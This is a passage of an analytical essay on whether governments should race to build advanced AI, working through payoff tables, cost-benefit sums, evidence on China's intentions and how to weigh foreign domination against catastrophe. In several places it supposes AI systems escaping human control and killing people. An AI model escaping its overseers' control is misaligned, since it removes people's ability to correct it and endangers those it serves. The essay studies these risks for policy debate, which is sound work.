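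The zeros appear because spending is worthwhile only if it removes enough risk to justify what people give up. In a simplified version of the model, this requires *ξ* × *T* × *W* to be greater than 1. Here *ξ* is the fraction of the avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years of spending, and *W* is the value of the lives that the avoidable risk threatens, measured in years of GDP. In the central case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk is ten times smaller, or the spending is five times less effective, the product falls below 1 and it is best to spend nothing.

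### What if nobody agrees on the probabilities?

Both calculations depend on numbers that nobody can check. Shulman and Thornley admit that their estimates of AI risk are "the most speculative" they use, because human-level AGI did not yet exist. They also mention that AI researchers gave implausibly different answers in one survey when the questions changed slightly. DT Next, an Indian newspaper, describes some of the figures behind Jones's results as "guesstimates". Running millions of simulations doesn't solve this, because Jones had to choose the range of risks to feed into them.

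Shulman and Thornley can defend their pandemic measures without predicting an unprecedented disaster. They suppose that a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 happens about once a century and costs the United States $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly chance by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than they expect the measures to cost. Measures against AI catastrophes are harder to defend because there is no similar record of such catastrophes.

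These calculations count only people alive today or soon to be born, and a 0.1-point risk is about the size of many risks that governments already regulate. This weakens the objection that multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can seem to justify almost any sacrifice, though that is a reasonable worry about arguments that depend on trillions of future lives. But the official value of a life comes from small risks to individuals, and it becomes less meaningful when the risk is large. At $10 million each, all Americans together would be worth $3,400 trillion, which is more than 100 times what the country produces in a year and more than anyone could pay.

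These sums also don't directly show that a government should slow AI down. Shulman and Thornley mostly propose paying for research and other precautions, and Jones assumes that AI development will continue. Slowing it could cause deaths as well as cost money. Jones found in earlier work that if AI reduces mortality, fairly large risks can be worth taking. About 3 million Americans die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 300,000 deaths, almost as many as the 340,000 lives saved in the first example. However, the people who died during the delay would mostly be old, while a catastrophe would also kill the young.

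A government that cannot estimate the risk can still calculate how much a policy would have to reduce it to be worthwhile. Suppose a slowdown cost each American a total of $850, or 1% of a year's output per person. At $10 million per life, it would be worth the money if it cut each person's risk of death by about 1 in 12,000. Most people who take AI risk seriously would think a real slowdown could do that. But this has to be the overall reduction in risk, after accounting for any danger a rival would pose by going ahead.

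## When does the duty to citizens require restraint?

Whether a government should hold back depends partly on what its rival does. Each country can race or hold back, so there are four possible outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum label them N (both hold back), UR (only the government's own country races), R (both race) and UN (only the rival races). To work out what it owes its citizens, the government has to ask which policy is better for them if the rival holds back, and which is better if the rival races.

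In the earlier example of two governments, both questions always had the same answer, because each government that accelerated added the same amount, *h*, to the risk of catastrophe. But the first country to race might add more danger than the second, or less. A single careless project could cause a worldwide loss of control, so a second might add little danger. The danger of war, however, comes largely from having two competitors, so the second country to race might add most of it.

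The table allows for this. As before, each government that races moves *g* = 3 points of domination risk from its own people to the other's. The last four columns of numbers show the change in total risk to one government's own people, so lower is better.

| Situation | Risk added by the first racer | Risk added by the second | Both hold back (N) | Races alone (UR) | Both race (R) | Holds back alone (UN) |
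|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | +4 | +5 |
| Trust dilemma | 4 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +5 | +7 |
| Chicken | 1 | 4 | 0 | −2 | +5 | +4 |
| Racing is worse either way | 4 | 4 | 0 | +1 | +8 | +7 |

### What the duty requires in each case

When *h* = 2, the earlier example is a prisoner's dilemma, and the government should seek an agreement. Each side could gain 1 point by cheating, so the agreement needs a penalty worth more than 1 point. If no such agreement is possible and the rival will race regardless, the duty to compatriots favours racing.

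In the trust dilemma, neither government gains by racing while the other holds back, so assurance matters more than penalties. Each government needs good reason to believe that the other is holding back, and verification could provide it. But a government that expects its rival to race should race too, so two governments that prefer mutual restraint can end up racing because neither trusts the other.

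*Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) illustrates the game of chicken with the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff. Whoever swerves first loses, but if neither swerves, both die. In the AI version, people do best if their government races alone, but if the rival is already racing, they are safer if their government gives way.

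In a game of chicken, the most urgent task is to avoid a collision. A government may have to give way to a rival that has gone too far to stop, or agree in advance which country will go ahead and what the other will get in return. Each government is tempted to convince its rival that it will never give way. If both succeed, they collide, which is the outcome they most wanted to avoid.

Babic and Wong think that AI competition is a stag hunt, another name for a trust dilemma, because one country's use of an AI model does not stop another country from using it. This reasonably describes trade in ordinary AI but applies less well to a decisive advantage, since two countries cannot both dominate each other.

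When racing is worse for a government's citizens whether or not its rival races, as in the earlier example with *h* = 4, the government should hold back even if the rival doesn't. Grace (2026) suggests in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that this case deserves more attention, writing that going fast "is not clearly good, even selfishly". The government would still have a strong reason to persuade its rival to stop, because its people would face 7 points of added risk if the rival raced. It would also have a good argument, since a rival in the same position would endanger its own people by racing.

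### Do the dangers of a race remove the reason to race?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the situation as supporters of racing see it, then change the payoffs as their argument proceeds. Higher numbers mean greater benefit.

| Stage of the argument | N | UR | R | UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
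| After adding the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Counting the dangers of a race makes mutual racing worse for both countries, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma because each country does better by racing whatever the other does.

In the third row, racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that racing is therefore no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the one that does better whatever the rival does. But racing is still never worse than restraint. It does equally well if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. If there is a 90% chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is worth 2.7 on average and racing is worth 2.8. The two policies are equal only if the rival is certain to hold back.

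So the doubts about domination do not show that racing is against a country's interests. Showing that requires a reason to think either that mutual restraint is better than racing alone or that racing makes the rival more likely to race, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons for both.

If the rival responds to what the government does, restraint can be the better choice even with the payoffs in the third row. If the rival is certain to race when the government races, racing is worth 1, and restraint is worth more than that if it raises the rival's chance of holding back above one in three. If the rival has an even chance of holding back when the government races, racing is worth 2, and restraint is worth more only if it raises that chance above two in three.

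The bottom row adds a benefit to mutual restraint, raising its value to 5. This produces a trust dilemma, in which racing can be a mistake. But much of the added benefit comes from things the countries would have to do together, such as developing safety techniques and preventing misuse, so they would not receive all of it if they each held back independently. Deterrence seems to belong in a different column. If a country expects sabotage when it races alone, the natural change is to lower UR, although this also makes restraint more attractive by comparison.

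The payoffs may form a trust dilemma even without any benefits from joint projects. The second row subtracts points for the dangers of racing only when both countries race, but a country racing alone could also lose control of its AI or see a small group misuse it. Taking 1 point from UR for these dangers, and another for the doubts about domination, would reduce it from 4 to 2, making mutual restraint better than racing alone.

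All four rows assume that a government whose rival is racing does better by racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure about this and note that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's decisive advantage, a possibility their numbers don't reflect. If mutual racing carried enough extra risk of extinction, R would fall below UN, and a government should hold back even against a rival that raced.

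### How confident must a government be?

In a trust dilemma, the right policy depends on how likely the rival is to hold back. Call that probability *p*, and suppose for now that the government's own choice does not affect it. Restraint is worth *p*N + (1 − *p*)UN on average, and racing is worth *p*UR + (1 − *p*)R. Restraint is better when

*p* > (R − UN) / ((R − UN) + (N − UR)).

By holding back, a government loses R − UN if its rival races and gains N − UR if its rival also holds back. With the payoffs in the bottom row of the table above, the required probability is 1/(1 + 2), or one in three.

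Katzke and Futerman also argue that the race is a trust dilemma, and they print these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| Defect | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Katzke and Futerman write that if one player defects, the other does better by defecting too. Their table fits this only if the first number in each cell belongs to the player who chooses the column. By convention it belongs to the player who chooses the row, but then a player facing a rival who defects would get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and should cooperate whatever the rival does. With the first number assigned to the column player, N is 10, UR is 2, R is 1 and UN is 0, and a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance, about 11%, that its rival will do the same.

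Katzke and Futerman conclude from payoffs like these that cooperation could be worthwhile even if verification were far from perfect. They say that the required probability falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, but it also depends on the value of racing alone. If UR were 9 instead of 2, that gap would stay the same, but the required probability would rise from 11% to 50%. A government needs little trust only if racing alone would be almost as bad for its people as a race between both countries. Katzke and Futerman have reasons to believe this, since they think a lone racer would risk war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home.

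The payoffs in both sets of tables are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to pay attention to their order, not their sizes. The order is enough to distinguish a trust dilemma from a prisoner's dilemma, but a government can't use it to work out whether it needs to be 11% or 90% sure of its rival.

Katzke and Futerman give another example of how a government could reasonably choose to build superintelligence despite the danger. In it, the United States believes that if it builds the system, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control. Building therefore reduces the chance of disaster from 20% to 10%.

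This calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If the United States thought China had less than a 10% chance of building superintelligence, it should hold back. It should also hold back if it considered Chinese dominance only a third as bad as losing control and thought China was as likely as the United States to lose control. Holding back would then be as bad as an 8% chance of losing control, compared with 10% for going ahead.

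### What turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), derives the payoffs from a few simpler quantities. Two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development. Only one reaches AGI first, and it receives *A* while the other receives *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, each country's payoff falls by *c* to reflect the added risk of catastrophe.

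Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is one quarter. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 25 percentage points, whatever the other country does. Being first is worth 8 more than being second, so the expected gain is 2. In general the gain is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and the result depends on whether this gain is larger than *c*.

| Shared cost | N | UR | R | UN | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
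| *c* = 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *c* = 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 | Trust dilemma |

In the trust dilemma, the required probability simplifies to the gain from accelerating divided by *c*. If *c* = 3, a government must be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back, but if *c* = 8, it needs to be only a quarter sure.

In this model, a government never has reason to hold back against a rival that is racing, because one country's acceleration brings the whole cost *c* and a second country adds no danger by joining in. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations. If the second country to accelerate added another 3 points of cost, the *c* = 3 example would become a case for holding back even if the rival races. The *c* = 1 example would become a game of chicken, which Abraham and colleagues consider unrealistic under their assumptions.

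They also consider two countries that invest in AI round after round until one reaches AGI. Until then, both benefit from less advanced AI. If each country keeps to one policy throughout, mutual restraint can be stable even when the gain from accelerating exceeds *c*, provided that each country benefits more before AGI arrives from holding back together than from accelerating alone. With *c* = 1, this extra benefit must exceed 0.11 per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 1 if the chance is 50%. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI seems distant. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, but the threat works only if cheating is detectable. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), likewise finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could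 create conditions for cooperation.

A philosophy teacher's essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), calculates how likely loss of control must be before an agreement becomes possible. It assumes that losing the race is as bad as winning is good, and that disaster follows if the winner loses control of its AI. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma once the chance of losing control exceeds 10%, and the threshold falls to 1% if disaster is 99 times as bad. The essay replies to people who think the chance would have to be well over 50%, which is true only if disaster is no worse than winning is good.

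The essay shows that a stable agreement is possible at fairly low levels of danger, but each side may still need a lot of confidence in the other. In the first example, when the chance of losing control is exactly 10%, restraint is only as good as racing even if the rival is certain to hold back. At 20%, a government needs to be at least 44% sure that its rival will hold back, and at 30%, at least 26% sure.

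The essay also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause the disaster. In a reply to a reader, its author accepts that if the loser's AI could cause it too, holding back alone could be the best policy over a wide range of risks. Suppose each country's system has the same independent chance of escaping control, and either escape would be a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good. A simple calculation suggests that once that chance exceeds about 11%, a government does better by holding back even if its rival races, because a second dangerous system adds more risk than it removes.

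People who expect the first superintelligence to prevent all others will reject this calculation, because they think the loser's system would never matter. Those who expect several powerful systems to coexist have more reason to accept it, and less reason to think the winner would gain a decisive advantage.

### Is China racing?

A government in a trust dilemma needs evidence about what its rival will do. Rendall and colleagues rely partly on two studies by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment and use of resources supported the view that it was racing to AGI. It concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with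 three colleagues, examines how technology companies and other industry figures have influenced the idea of a race.

There is other evidence that governments are not in an all-out race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers released many leading models for anyone to download. Governments in such a race would probably have stopped much of this. Abraham and colleagues mention signs that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. That would make building those models first less valuable to China than it is to the United States.

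American policy has not been consistent either. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to China if the American government received 25% of the proceeds. Rendall and colleagues take such decisions as a sign that the United States, despite its rhetoric, has not always acted like a country in a race.

Some evidence points the other way. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence, and that some Americans had noticed. Public evidence is also a poor guide to a secret programme, since a government could hide a data centre inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Ordinary commercial AI might even improve gradually until it became superintelligent, so a country could develop superintelligence without its government deciding to race.

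On balance, the evidence supports Rendall and colleagues' judgement that China is not yet set on racing. This weakens the claim that America must race because China already is. But the probability in the formula concerns what China will do later, when superintelligence may look closer and China's leaders may understand the stakes better. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, but acknowledges that it is hard to know what to make of this. A leader who fears losing control has a reason to hold back, but may also fear that a less careful rival will build superintelligence first.

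### Would American racing provoke China?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races makes its opponent substantially more likely to race too. The opponent may decide that it has to race to avoid domination, or that an agreement is no longer possible. A government that races because it expects its rival to do so may therefore cause the race it feared. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative of a race becomes widely accepted.

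This is plausible, but it is mostly a prediction about how leaders would reason. How strongly China would react depends on which situation its leaders think they are in. If they see a prisoner's dilemma they cannot escape, they will race anyway and American restraint will achieve little. If they see a trust dilemma, American racing gives them a good reason to race. If they see a game of chicken, a determined American effort might persuade them to give way, as some supporters of racing hope.

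These mistakes have different consequences. If the United States holds back because it wrongly believes that China will follow, China may gain a lead. If the United States races to frighten China into giving way, but China's leaders wanted assurance, it will start the race both countries wanted to avoid. Since China does not yet seem to be racing, the United States still has some time to learn how China would respond to an offer.

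Abraham and colleagues admit that their model leaves out such differences in perception, since it assumes that both countries agree about the risks and rewards. They suggest the results would change if one country could shift more of the danger onto others or gain more by winning. One country might then be in a trust dilemma while the other was in a prisoner's dilemma. Assurance would satisfy the first, but an agreement would also need penalties that the second took seriously.

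### Rulers who gain when citizens lose

Leaders may benefit from a race that makes their citizens less safe, a possibility the analysis so far has left out by giving each country a single set of payoffs. They might gain personal power from controlling the winning AI, or win votes by promising victory. Companies may gain contracts and lighter regulation. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry. They compare it to past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

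Leaders might also race in the hope of living longer. A reader commenting on the essay about the prisoner's dilemma points out that getting superintelligence quickly could determine whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. Elderly citizens could share this motive, so it is not purely a ruler's interest. But a leader near the end of life has less to lose from a catastrophe than most of the people who would bear the risk.

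Private gains like these can turn a trust dilemma for citizens into a prisoner's dilemma for their leaders. Suppose a leader faces the payoffs in the bottom row of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, and also personally gains 3 points if the country races alone and 1 if both countries race.

| | N | UR | R | UN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Leader | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

If the rival holds back, the citizens lose 2 points when their country races, but the leader gains 1. The leader is therefore tempted to race whatever the rival does, even though the citizens are safer if both countries hold back.

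The argument from duty still holds here, because what a government owes its citizens depends on their payoffs and not on its leaders' ambitions. A leader who raced for personal gain in this example would be failing the citizens even if the country won. But the argument is harder to apply, because foreign governments have to predict what the leader will do and so must take the leader's payoffs into account. Two peoples who would both benefit from an agreement based on trust may need one with penalties, because neither can rely on the other's rulers. They may also need rules at home that stop leaders and companies from profiting by breaking the agreement.

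Racing is not always in a leader's interest. A leader who is already powerful has a lot to lose in a war, and a superintelligence that escaped human control could end any government's rule.

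## Would a rival's lead be worse for those citizens?

Payoff tables for an AI race usually give the lowest score to a country that holds back while its rival races. Many supporters of racing think this score is right, because they expect a hostile government with superintelligence to endanger the country's citizens more than the race itself would.

### The case for fearing a rival's lead

Aschenbrenner gives one of the fullest versions of this argument in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compares a country without superintelligence to Iraq in the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of it. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligent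 systems could do decades of military research in a few years, so a lead of one to three years might be as decisive as the coalition's. Even a few months' lead might be decisive if AI improved itself quickly enough.

He also fears that nobody could remove a dictator who had superintelligence. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could rebel. Robots built to obey one leader would not rebel, and AI systems could check every citizen for signs of dissent. If such a ruler controlled other countries too, their people might lose their freedom for good. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing but call the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable.

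In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a data centre with the abilities of 100 million geniuses. A government could assign 10 million of them each to military strategy, drone manufacture and weapons research. He writes that a nation three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

In September 2026 Amodei combined this fear with the fear of losing control of AI. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him agreeing with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to take risks with alignment that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if those projects avoided disaster, he says, they could dominate democracies militarily. If the United States held back and China did not,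 a Chinese system might therefore escape control and kill Americans, or China might keep control of it and use it to rule them.

Many other Americans share the fear of falling behind. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote an essay, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that calls Chinese dominance in AI the technology's greatest risk.

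Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls building AI too fast reckless, but he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would support a pause in developing the most advanced AI if it included China and other countries could verify it, but warned against an American pause without China. A government whose country is ahead could therefore accept everything Amodei says about China and still slow down considerably, as long as it kept its lead.

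### What could a leading rival do?

Bauschard complains that people who warn of a Chinese lead rarely say what China would lead in. One country could have the best models while another has better robots or more factories. An AI system cannot fly a drone until someone has mined the minerals, made the parts and trained a military unit to use it. He argues that a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. For example, China would have a serious advantage if it could attack American weapons through their software and the United States could not detect the attack or recover from it.

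Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to solve the manufacturing problem too. Robots would build factories, which would build more robots, and the leading economy might grow by tens of percent a year. This is a good answer if the lead lasts for years, because factories take time to build. For a lead of a few months, he relies on faster methods, such as hacking that could shut down an enemy's armed forces. These seem more speculative, and they would have to work against a country with its own advanced AI.

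Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of levels to show why the size of the gap matters. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one just behind it. They doubt that a leader could get so far ahead, because catching up may be easier than making the next advance, and because a determined government can probably steal a leading model. AI companies cannot yet protect their systems against the best-resourced foreign agencies. They are writing about an American lead, but American agencies could presumably copy or steal from a Chinese leader too. A country that slowed down by six months and kept its research going might therefore remain close enough to protect itself.

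That reassurance is weaker if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, because a small gap could then become a large one before the slower country had time to respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this possibility but point out that such rapid progress would also make it harder for the leading country to keep control of its AI. A country that lost control could not use its AI to dominate anyone, so domination would be less likely, but only because a catastrophe would be more likely.

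Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey China. This is a little unfair, since the passage Bauschard quotes covers both possibilities. Still, the more likely China is to lose control of a superintelligence, the less likely it is to rule anyone with it, so a government that fears both outcomes cannot give full weight to both.

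### What would a rival want to do?

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) lists a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship among the worst possibilities. A critical essay, *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, notes that he fears a Chinese lead because China is an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance state, yet admits that the Chinese people are most likely to suffer from its repression. The essay objects that authoritarianism describes how a government treats its own people and does not show that the country threatens others.

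The objection is correct but incomplete. Democracies have invaded other countries, and some dictatorships have left their neighbours alone. Much of Aschenbrenner's evidence against the Chinese government, such as its detention of about a million Uyghurs and its crackdown in Hong Kong, concerns people it already governs. He also cites its aim of taking Taiwan and its wish for a world order centred on China, which are more relevant. But China regards Taiwan as its own territory, so its policy there is weak evidence that it would want to govern Americans. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that he does not know what the Chinese leadership intends and that it might behave responsibly even with superintelligence.

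His better argument is that power can change what a government wants. A state that cannot dominate the world has little reason to plan for it, so its present behaviour may be a poor guide to what it would do if it could easily disarm every rival. Its leaders might also change. Aschenbrenner expects that anyone with superintelligence would be strongly tempted to use it to crush opposition. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care most about survival. For such a state, being completely at an adversary's mercy is among the worst possible outcomes, even if the adversary currently means no harm.

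A leading rival could also coerce other countries in self-defense. If China had superintelligence and expected the United States to build it soon, it might demand that the Americans stop. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world. If a cautious American government would do that, Americans should expect a cautious Chinese government to do the same.

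Coercion for defensive reasons might be fairly limited, however. China could forbid the United States to build superintelligence but otherwise let Americans govern themselves. It could go further and dictate American foreign policy, or it could replace the American government and put everyone under surveillance. During the Cold War, Finland deferred to the Soviet Union in foreign affairs but kept its elections and a market economy. Many Americans would hate having to defer to China in this way, but they would keep most of their everyday freedoms. The argument that power changes aims suggests that some coercion is likely, but it gives less reason to expect China to take over daily life in a distant country.

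Chinese reactions to Amodei's proposals do little to settle whether a rival's lead would be worse. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes a technology commentator who calls Amodei's claims about China groundless and blames commercial motives. Anthropic does compete with Chinese companies, which is a reason to check Amodei's claims, but it doesn't make him wrong. A denial is weak evidence too, because a government planning to dominate others would also deny it.

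Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked the American government not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. He hopes these restrictions will widen the American lead over the next three to five years. A Chinese official could reasonably ask what the United States would do with that lead, and might decide, by the same argument, that China owed it to its own people to catch up.

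### Comparing domination with catastrophe

In the earlier example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States faces a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. Katzke and Futerman count Chinese dominance and a loss of control as equally bad, but citizens might consider one worse than the other.

Let *d* be how bad domination would be for the citizens, as a share of how bad a catastrophe would be for them. If *d* is 1, the two are equally bad, and if *d* is 0.25, domination is a quarter as bad. Suppose also that China's project would carry the same 10% risk of catastrophe as the American one, and that China would dominate the United States if it kept control. If the United States holds back, there are two ways for things to go wrong:

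- China builds superintelligence and loses control, with probability 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02.
- China builds superintelligence, keeps control and dominates, with probability 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18.

The expected harm is therefore 0.02 + 0.18*d* for restraint and 0.10 for racing. Restraint is better if *d* is below 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. A government that thinks domination is half as bad as catastrophe (*d* = 0.5) should race, because the expected harm of restraint is then 0.11.

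Now suppose China is certain to build superintelligence. The expected loss from restraint is 0.10 + 0.90*d*. Racing is better for any *d* above zero if it adds nothing to the 10% risk of catastrophe and gives the United States any chance of winning. But a race might make both projects more careless. If it raised the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 25% and guaranteed an American victory, the expected loss from racing would be 0.25, and restraint would be better only if *d* were below 0.15/0.90, or about 0.17.

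The same calculation works for other estimates. Call the chance that the rival builds superintelligence *q* and the chance that its project causes a catastrophe *c*. Let *r* be the total chance of catastrophe if the government races and is sure to win. Restraint is better when

*d* < (*r* − *qc*) / (*q*(1 − *c*)).

| Chance that the rival builds if the government holds back (*q*) | Chance that its project causes a catastrophe (*c*) | Chance of catastrophe if the government races (*r*) | Restraint is better if *d* is |
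|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10% | below 0.44 |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | below 0.11 |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | below 0 (never) |
| 100% | 10% | 25% | below 0.17 |
| 20% | 10% | 25% | below 1.28 |
| 20% | 30% | 10% | below 0.29 |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | below 0 (never) |

The case for restraint weakens quickly as the rival becomes more likely to go ahead, so evidence about China's plans matters a great deal. It also weakens if the rival would be more careless, as Amodei expects. If China's project had a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, the United States would face a 10% risk of catastrophe whether it raced or held back, and racing would let it avoid domination. But if racing raised the risk of catastrophe to 25% and China had only a 20% chance of building superintelligence, restraint would be better even if domination were as bad as catastrophe.

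These calculations rest on simplifying assumptions that favour racing, including that a racing country is sure to win and that victory leaves its citizens safe and free. If racing gave the United States only an even chance of beating a rival that was certain to build, the threshold in the fourth row would rise from 0.17 to about 0.29. The calculations also leave out the risk of war and treat China's choice as fixed, although American restraint might make China more likely to hold back.

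Another large simplification is that China always dominates if it keeps control of a superintelligence. Suppose instead that there is only a 50% chance that China could dominate the United States and, if it could, a 50% chance that it would. The risk of domination is then a quarter as large, so every threshold is four times as high. In Katzke and Futerman's case, restraint becomes better even if domination is as bad as catastrophe. In the fourth row, the threshold rises to 0.67. Doubts about China's abilities and intentions can affect the answer as much as the value of *d*.

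Some of the omissions favour restraint. The calculations leave out the medical and economic benefits of getting advanced AI sooner. They also leave out rivals other than China, although a third country might build superintelligence while the first two held back.

### How bad would domination be?

One way to estimate *d* is to imagine a choice between living under foreign domination and taking a gamble that will either keep everyone in the country free or kill them all. The highest chance of death that a person would accept is that person's *d*. Someone who would take a 10% risk but no more has a *d* of 0.1. Health economists use similar questions to compare an illness with death.

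Taken literally, the Cold War slogan "better dead than red" implies a *d* above 1, since it treats communist rule as worse than death. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's warning that officials in an AI race might reason the same way and, if falling behind seemed unacceptable, tolerate a more than 10% risk of losing control of AI.

During the Cold War, the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook debated this question in a 1958 exchange in the American magazine *The New Leader*. Russell preferred communist rule to human extinction, partly because he did not expect such a tyranny to last unchanged. Hook did not think survival justified every sacrifice, and he believed that the West's willingness to fight made both war and surrender less likely. Supporters of an AI race often hope that a strong effort will similarly protect their country from both a rival's lead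 and misaligned AI. But Hook was relying on deterrence, which works by influencing an enemy's decisions and would not make a misaligned AI system any safer.

The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, took a view close to Russell's. Discussing the possibility that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, he said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman take the quotation from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. If he thought the bomb would reduce the chance of Nazi rule by just 1 percentage point, that limit would imply a *d* of no more than 0.0003.

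Katzke and Futerman call Compton's position extreme. A government concerned only with its own citizens has less reason to accept it than Compton did, because he was thinking of all humanity. Extinction would kill everyone, while a rival's dominance might do little harm to many people outside the dominated country. Someone who counts everyone equally will therefore usually choose a lower *d* than someone who counts only the threatened country's people.

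Still, human extinction would kill a government's own citizens too. Katzke and Futerman quote the political scientist Nathan Sears, who observed that a threat to humanity's existence also threatens every nation's. They agree but point out that a state may face a less severe threat that is more likely.

Russell's hope that tyrannies change is less comforting if AI could make a dictatorship permanent, because future generations of citizens would then live under it too. But if humanity went extinct, those generations would never live, so permanence makes domination worse but not necessarily as bad as extinction. Whether it would be as bad depends on what life under it would be like. Most people who live under dictatorships seem to prefer their lives to death, which suggests a *d* well below 1 for existing kinds of repression. A regime with perfect surveillance could be much worse, especially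 for dissidents and minorities. A ruler who had AI to do the work and the policing would also have less need to keep ordinary people content.

For lasting authoritarian rule by a foreign power, a *d* between about 0.1 and 0.5 seems defensible. In Katzke and Futerman's original case, restraint is better for most of that range. If the rival is certain to build superintelligence, racing is better for most of the range, even when it adds 15 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. This last result assumes that the rival would certainly dominate and that racing would certainly prevent it, and few people should be that sure of either.

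### May a government take the gamble for everyone?

People may risk their own lives for freedom, but a government that races risks everyone's. Some citizens would rather die than live under foreign rule, but others would much rather live, and children are too young to decide. Citizens who disagree with the government cannot avoid the danger by refusing to take part.

A defender of racing can reply that restraint is also a gamble. It makes the citizens' freedom depend on what a rival will do, and the citizens have not agreed to that risk either. Governments risk lives in defensive wars without asking every citizen. If a policy needed each person's consent, a government could neither race nor hold back.

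The comparison with defensive war is a good reply to the claim that lack of consent alone rules out racing. But a defensive war usually puts some lives at risk to protect the rest, and the survivors can punish leaders who misjudged the danger. Human extinction would leave nobody to do so, and a permanent dictatorship would leave people alive but with no chance to correct the mistake. Imposing either danger on people is therefore harder to justify than the risks governments usually take for them.

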